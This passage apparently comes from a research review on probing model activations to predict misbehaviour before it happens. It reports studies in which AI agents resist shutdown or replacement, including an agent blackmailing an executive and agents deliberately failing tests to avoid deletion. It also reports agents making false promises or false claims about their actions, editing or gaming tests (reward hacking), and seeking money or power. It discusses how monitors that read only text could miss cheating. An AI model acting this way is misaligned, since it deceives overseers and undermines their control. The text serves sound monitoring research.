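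As in the refusal experiments, the activation just before the reply was the better predictor of the reply. But the experiment used only eight prompts, and it measured the outcome with the same vectors, a few tokens later. It shows that the activation at the colon carries information about the emotional tone of roughly the next sentence. It did not test whether the model gave good advice about the savings.

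*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that the Claude study also found distinct representations of the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. A monitor that used these could avoid some confusion between the user's emotions and the Assistant's. Tracking the Assistant's emotional state through a long task is harder. Hollowell recounts that Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate probe for a character's lasting emotional state, but the passages it scored highest had little emotional content.

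### Blackmail

In the best-known experiment, Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across scenarios like this one, but the released version rarely does.

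Sofroniew and colleagues tracked the "desperate" reading through one of these runs. It first rose while the model processed an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep quiet about the affair, so an alarm based on this reading could have gone off before Alex had considered doing anything wrong. The reading rose again as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left, spiked as the model decided on blackmail, and returned to normal when Alex went back to routine emails.

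Steering with the "desperate" vector increased blackmail, and steering with "calm" reduced it. The effects of the other emotions did not depend simply on whether the emotion was unpleasant. Moderate steering towards "angry" increased blackmail, but strong steering led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. If we counted only blackmail attempts, this would look like an improvement. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because nervousness normally makes the model hesitate. An alarm based on the sum of all negative emotions would therefore count nervousness as a sign of danger, even though it may restrain the model.

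One transcript cannot show that the "desperate" reading predicts blackmail. In the 78% of runs without blackmail, the model faced similar emails and deadlines, and its "desperate" readings may have been just as high. A test of prediction has to compare readings from runs with and without blackmail.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* makes such a comparison in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, though with a probe for the decision instead of an emotion vector. Given the same prompt every time, the model chose blackmail in about two-thirds of runs. When the model first noticed that it had leverage over the executive, the probe did not reliably predict its choice. By the end of the model's reasoning, the probe predicted the choice with moderate accuracy (AUROC about 0.74), but by then anyone could also have read the reasoning.

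Steering along the decision direction barely changed the rate of blackmail. Steering along a "desperate versus calm" direction, which the author built from 20 pairs of sentences, worked better:

| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Coherent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push towards calm | 0% | 73% |
| Mild push towards calm | 13% | 100% |
| None | 67% | 100% |
| Mild push towards desperate | 80% | 80% |
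| Strong push towards desperate | 0% | 7% |
| Strong push in random directions | 0% | 0% |

The coherence column matters because a model that writes incoherent text cannot blackmail anyone. With only 15 to 20 runs per condition, the rise from 67% to 80% could easily be chance. The fall to 13% is too large to be chance, but the experiment had no random-direction control for mild steering. The two directions also have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, and the author applied them at different layers and strengths, so it isn't clear that emotion caused the difference.

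### Cheating on impossible tasks

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern in programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, Claude had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property that allowed a shortcut, and submitted code that passed the tests but would not work on lists without that property. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The "desperate" reading rose after each failure, spiked when the model considered cheating and fell once the tests passed.

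Steering towards "calm" reduced cheating. Steering away from it increased cheating, and the model's text showed obvious signs of agitation, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the model's reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical.

A monitor that reads only text could miss cheating of that kind. But steering adds desperation without the events that normally cause it. In ordinary use, the desperation reading rises because the model keeps failing, and those failures appear in the transcript. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an emotion reading would beat a text baseline in practice.

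Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview gives examples without steering. In one, a broken tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around the problem. The "desperate" reading rose gradually, but the model was also writing code comments such as "# This is getting desperate". In another, the model had to prove an inequality that cannot be proved. The reading rose through its failed attempts and dropped when the model settled for a trivial special case. High readings sometimes came before reward hacking, but the report gives no figures for how often they came before honest work.

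### A rising reading before the model cheats

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) report some of those figures for three open-weight models in *Breaking Bad*. They built a direction they call "task badness" from 1,774 stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, were going well or badly. None of the stories involved cheating, and the story prompt ruled out emotional words. The reading rose when they told a model that its code had failed more times, levelling off at about ten failures, but not when they told it that the tests had taken longer.

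They then gave Qwen3.6-27B programming tasks with contradictory tests and told it not to edit the tests. In runs where the model eventually edited them, the reading rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length over the ten turns before the edit. In the other runs, it rose by 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 honest ones with an AUROC of 0.77 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.68 to 0.86). Directions for guilt, shame and remorse scored between 0.70 and 0.74.

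The reading helps predict cheating, but it would make a poor alarm. In 73% of the honest runs, it at some point reached the level at which the cheating runs cheated. The AUROC also comes from looking back from the moment of the cheat, or from a matched turn in the honest runs. A monitor in use would have to check every turn with no known cheat to look back from, which creates many more chances for a false alarm. It would also need to outperform another model reading Qwen's long written reasoning.

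Steering provides a second kind of evidence. On a task where Qwen normally cheated in 97% of runs, Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted several directions at equal strength:

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None, or a random direction | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |

So desperation matters in Qwen, but less than a broader sense that the work is going badly. At this strength the model still identified the contradiction between the tests, and it tried honest fixes for longer. At twice the strength it stopped cheating entirely, but for a worse reason: in 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the tests had passed when they had just failed.

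The natural rise is about ten times smaller than these steering strengths, so it probably explains only part of the cheating. On a second task, adding task badness at 12.5% of the activation's length raised cheating from 41% to 75%. If the effect were proportional, the natural rise of 2.3 points would increase cheating by about 6 percentage points. The researchers think steering at a single layer understates the effect, so the true figure could be higher.

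The link also varied between models and tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reading was equally high in runs that cheated and runs that failed without cheating, so it indicated failure rather than cheating. Subtracting the direction still cut cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%. Gemma-4-31B behaved more like Qwen on the impossible programming tasks. But on a business task where cheating meant opening a competitor's file, most of the cheating runs opened it after at most one rejection, and steering made no difference. The instructions left it unclear whether opening the file was allowed, so Gemma may not have treated it as cheating.

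## Wealth, power and survival choices before they are made

Researchers derived the desperation and "task badness" directions from stories, and only afterwards checked whether they were related to cheating. A probe can instead be trained directly on what a model goes on to do. In June 2026, Kortukov and colleagues trained such probes for six behaviours, including choosing money and avoiding shutdown.

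### Labelling a decision while it forms

The researchers studied four open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten responses to a prompt. The researchers cut every response after its first sentence, after its second and so on, and had the model continue from each cut ten times (30 times for the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B). They labelled each cut with the share of its continuations that ended in the behaviour.

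In this invented example, a model has to choose between keeping a $10,000 fee and giving it to charity:

| Last sentence before the cut | Continuations that keep the fee | Label | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The question is what to do with a fee." | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| "The money could pay for more computing power." | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| "But the charity needs it more than I do." | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
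| "I'll choose the charity." | 0 of 10 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Kortukov and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict each label from one layer's activation at the end of the corresponding sentence. They scored this probe by mean absolute error and accuracy. The mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and label, here (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 4, or 0.125. Accuracy is the share of predictions on the same side of 0.5 as the label. A label of exactly 0.5 counts as low, so the probe gets the first cut wrong and has an accuracy of 75%.

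Resampling shows roughly when a model's choice becomes fixed, but it took up to 40 hours for a single model and behaviour. A probe needs only the activations the model has already computed, so it could run while the model is in use.

### Six behaviours

The researchers trained each probe on 100 prompts and tested it on 100 others.

| Behaviour | Task | What counted as the behaviour | Typical error |
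|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | Choose A or B | Taking a smaller reward now over a larger one later | 0.2–0.3 |
| Wealth seeking | Choose A or B | Preferring money for itself | 0.2–0.3 |
| Survival instinct | Choose A or B | Preferring to keep running | 0.2–0.3 |
| Refusal | Answer a harmful request | Helping, according to a judge model | 0.1–0.2 |
| Prompt injection | Follow an instruction about a text with a second instruction hidden in it | Including a word that answers the hidden instruction | 0.1–0.2 |
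| Sycophancy | Judge a dispute in which most readers blamed the user | Siding with the user | 0.1–0.2 |

The probes' accuracy ranged from 64% to 91%, was highest for refusal, and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. In every combination, the probes had lower errors than random guessing or predicting the average rate.

Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. If a model's true rate at a cut is 0.5, a label based on ten continuations will be off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect probe would appear to have an error of 0.12. The free-form probes may therefore be close to the lowest measurable error at some cuts.

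The accuracy figures are harder to judge because some behaviours were rare. For example, gpt-oss-20b gave the wealth-seeking answer only 7.7% of the time. That answer can't have been the more likely outcome at many cuts, so a predictor that always predicted "no" would have been right roughly 85% of the time or more.

The wealth and survival probes were among the less precise ones, possibly because the multiple-choice questions resemble one another more than the free-form prompts do. Among the free-form prompts, a model is much more likely to refuse a request for a bomb recipe than one for a rude joke, though both are in some sense harmful, and a probe can learn this from the prompt. With the multiple-choice questions, a probe has to rely more on the model's reasoning so far.

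These questions also measure what a model says it would choose, since its answer doesn't lead to it actually receiving money or being shut down. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) warns that a model might express a desire for power merely because its training data contains similar text. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which made a small model choose between "KEEP" and "STOP", also notes that choosing "KEEP" does not demonstrate a motive to survive. By the compatibility principle, a probe trained on such answers should predict other answers better than it predicts what an agent does with a company's servers.

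### Detection features in early reasoning

Kortukov and colleagues then trained a second set of probes in the same way, but only on activations from the finished answers. The behaviour has already happened by that point, so these probes rely on detection features, while the probes trained on every sentence can also use prediction features.

The researchers compared the two kinds of probe in the early, middle and late parts of the reasoning. The detection probes predicted the outcome significantly worse for all six behaviours. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning, and in the answer itself the two kinds did about equally well. Early in the reasoning, then, a probe that recognises a wealth-seeking answer predicts poorly whether the model will give one.

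Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behaviour differently. That may be right, but part of the gap could come from how they trained and scored the detection probes. Nearly every finished answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't, so a probe trained on answers learns to predict values close to 0 or 1. If the true rate early in the reasoning is 0.6 and the probe predicts 1.0, its error is 0.4 even if it has the right direction. The detection probes were also never trained on activations from the middle of the reasoning, so their threshold could be in the wrong place. Comparing AUROCs would remove both problems.

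Researchers can also use a detection probe earlier by applying it to predicted activations. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) forecasts the activations of an answer before the model has written its first token, then applies probes trained on real answers to the forecast. In all four comparisons, the best-performing kind of forecast worked better than predicting behaviour directly from the prompt's activations, though some gains were small.

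### The missing text baseline

Kortukov and colleagues compared their probes only with random guesses and the average rate, not with a text baseline. This is the study's main gap, because reasoning such as "the charity needs it more than I do" often reveals the decision. An even simpler check for the multiple-choice questions is to stop the model at the cut, ask for its answer and compare the probabilities of "A" and "B".

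A second experiment shows that the probes do more than recognise which prompts tend to produce the behaviour. The researchers had each model write ten candidates for its next sentence, used a probe to score them, kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted rate of the behaviour, and repeated this until the response was complete. This method doesn't change the model's activations, and it can work only if the probe distinguishes between different continuations of the same prompt.

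| Model | Wealth-seeking answers: lowest scores kept / no selection / highest scores kept | Survival answers: lowest scores kept / no selection / highest scores kept |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15% / 43% / 81% | 23% / 47% / 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% / 13% / 39% | 33% / 50% / 70% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6% / 8% / 25% | 35% / 52% / 63% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% / 13% / 32% | 20% / 41% / 70% |

Both behaviours moved in the intended direction in all four models. The effects are large for probes with an error of 0.2 to 0.3, but the selection happens at every sentence, so slight advantages can add up. The 25% figure for gpt-oss-20b excludes the 18% of responses that had no readable answer. A language model that chose sentences by reading them might do as well, but the researchers did not test one.

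Other studies have compared early activation readings with text, with mixed results. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found that activations during reasoning were more reliable than the written reasoning for predicting whether the final response would be safe. Some of its text monitors, such as GPT-4.1, had instructions but no training examples. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted a model's sensitivity to misleading shortcuts in physics problems better than any text-based predictor. But it beat a simple measure of the model's uncertainty, fitted to the same task, by only 0.033 in AUROC, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.141.

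Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, tested how far ahead any such advantage reaches. They had four models write 2,000 stories and divided these into events, such as a character changing their mind or two friends falling out. Probes predicted the type of an event at least four events ahead better than a guess based on how common each type is. But they significantly outperformed predictors given the story so far only for the next event. The range may be even shorter in ordinary text. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes for the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each token is.

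### An agent's next moves

Predicting an answer is simpler than predicting a course of action. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate small grids towards a goal, one step at a time, with the whole grid visible in the prompt. They trained a small decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations.

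The decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time using activations from after the model had reasoned about it, and 41.5% of the time using activations from before. Random guessing among the four directions would be correct 25% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for longer sequences of moves. Activations from before reasoning worked better for these, but even with them the decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to predict from activations, but later moves harder.

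Random guessing is a very weak baseline here. Someone who knew only that the goal was up and to the right would choose between two sensible moves, and in an open grid would be right about half the time. The model's own output is a stronger baseline. Arghal and colleagues mention in a footnote that, after reasoning, the model gives nearly all its probability to a single move, so its output would predict the next step much better than the decoder's 66%.

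The researchers also decoded a map of the grid from the activations and checked whether the agent's moves were optimal on it. On average, 82.5% were, compared with about 87% on the real grid, which is given in the prompt. The decoded map was more useful for explaining mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% were optimal on the decoded one, as if the agent had slightly misjudged its own position or the goal's. Some of these matches could be chance, because a map with the goal in the wrong place will make some bad moves look good. Replacing activations at a single layer did not change what the agent did.

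### The path not taken

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for the route that a model considers and rejects, which is harder to read. Gemma-4-31B chose between two branches of a small network described in the prompt. Just before the model answered, Sion used a probe to identify which of six candidates was the second stop on the branch it would not choose. Sion counted a success only when the probe was right for both matched networks, which would happen by chance about 2.8% of the time.

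The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's actual choice succeeded on 19.5%. Because the baseline was given the choice and the target was the other branch, this result doesn't show that text predicts choices better than activations do. In later exploratory tests, a simple probe predicted the model's coming choice with 97% to 100% accuracy, depending on the layer.

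The failure was partly due to the probe, which could not reliably identify even labels printed in the prompt. An improved probe identified the stop on the rejected branch with 69% accuracy, but Sion noticed that only two stops were possible at that point. A control that identified the stop on the chosen branch and then picked the other one reached 82%. In a redesigned task that ruled out this shortcut, the probe's accuracy was 76% for the chosen branch and 52% for the rejected one, where guessing gives 50%. This is weak evidence that the model represents nothing about the rejected branch, but similar shortcuts could undermine other claims to have read an agent's alternative plans.

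### A direction for power

Zou and colleagues tried to read power-seeking from activations before these experiments, in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They computed directions for several kinds of power, including economic, military and coercive power, from pairs of scenarios in which one involved more power than the other. To track the model's own inclination to seek power, they got better results than these directions gave by contrasting the model's activations under instructions to act in opposite ways.

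The researchers' evidence that the resulting reading tracked behaviour was an illustrative example in which the power and immorality readings rose when an uncensored model considered threatening children with a gun to get money. But the immorality reading also rose on the words "use the gun" in a harmless reply, and they acknowledged that the reading might not reliably track intent.

They then trained a small set of added weights to push two LLaMA-2 models towards or away from power-seeking and immorality, and had them play 30 text adventure games that score how much power a player acquires:

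| Model | Pushed away from power | No push | Pushed towards power |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 100.0 | 106.2 | 108.0 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 99.9 | 105.4 | 105.5 |

Steering the models away from power lowered their scores by 5% to 6%, while steering them towards it made almost no difference, especially in the larger model. The researchers steered on power and immorality together, so the table doesn't show the separate effect of each. They did not test whether the power reading, without any steering, predicted which games or moves would have high scores.

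Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, changed power-seeking answers much more, with a much cruder intervention. In six alignment-trained models, they replaced all the activations at one layer with those from a version of the model before alignment training, then let the remaining layers finish the reply as usual. When they did this at a deep enough layer, most of the models gave power-seeking answers to more than 60% of the questions. Qwen2.5-14B was the exception and still gave acceptable answers to about 70%.

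This shows that the later layers, despite their training, cannot restore the acceptable answer when they receive the old activations. It provides little evidence about a power direction, because the swap replaces everything the model has computed about the question. It also doesn't show which layers the training changed. Sharma and Trivedi point out that training could have changed only the earlier layers, or it could have changed the later layers too without enabling them to override the old activations.

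### Too few cases of power-seeking

To validate a power probe properly, researchers need a model that sometimes seeks power and sometimes doesn't. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm and colleagues tested models as Linux administrators and found very little power-seeking to predict. Their judge flagged it in 1.82% of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers then reduced the count to 40 cases. Threatening to terminate the model if it failed too many tests did not increase the rate. The judge flagged 1.0% of tasks with the threat alone and 2.0% without any added pressure.

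Each model has its own activations, so a probe must be trained separately for each model. Claude Opus 4.6, with a corrected rate of about 1%, would have around four cases in its 400 tasks. If a probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on those tasks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.47 to 1, so the researchers couldn't distinguish its performance from chance. They also couldn't build the probe, because outsiders have no access to the activations of any of the seven models. When Azarm and colleagues instead told a model to acquire privileges and ignore signals to stop, the judge flagged all 40 runs. But a probe that separates those runs from ordinary ones may only be detecting the instructions.

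The count of power-seeking also depends on what qualifies. Partway through their task, the models received a security alert, with a verification code, telling them to abandon it. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of these alerts as attempts at manipulation, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs because it considered the alerts unverified. Azarm and colleagues recorded this separately as "resistance to goal modification". Their own definition of power-seeking includes resisting oversight, and if they had counted these refusals as that, the rates for these two models would have been many times higher.

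### Survival depends on the scenario

Self-preservation is easier to provoke. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so for many models there are plenty of cases to train and test a probe on.

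However, much of the variation comes from the scenario. Agents showed self-preservation in 69% of episodes when the decision was whether to give up access or computing power. When the researchers replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, agents' self-preservation blocked the change in 12% of episodes, down from 24%. Both a probe and a text baseline could therefore predict survival behaviour fairly well by detecting deletion or a loss of access in the prompt.

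*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) found an even larger effect of framing. GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83.3% of cases when the scenario was about survival and 16.7% when it was presented as a game. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two other studies and judged the evidence for self-preservation weakly positive, because dramatic scenarios make it hard to tell whether a model is trying to preserve itself or responding to the setup.

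Similar actions can also have different causes. Zhang and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Another agent deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to its deletion, and in 5% when it would not. A reading of an agent's concern for its own survival might predict the failed test but miss the clinic case, where the agent may be protecting the notes. The self-preservation label is also disputable in some cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a self-preservation rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person, which a cautious employee might also do.

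Activations might still add useful information here, because the conversation is often misleading. In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the requested step and never did, and in another 9% it falsely claimed to have taken a step. A monitor that reads only the agent's words could easily mistake both for obedience, but the record of tool calls shows what the agent did. Five of the 15 models have open weights, so researchers could read their activations when the person hands over the decision, then use the tool calls to label what the agent did in each run. They would need many runs of each scenario to test whether the activations distinguish kept promises from broken ones, and most models in the study had only two.
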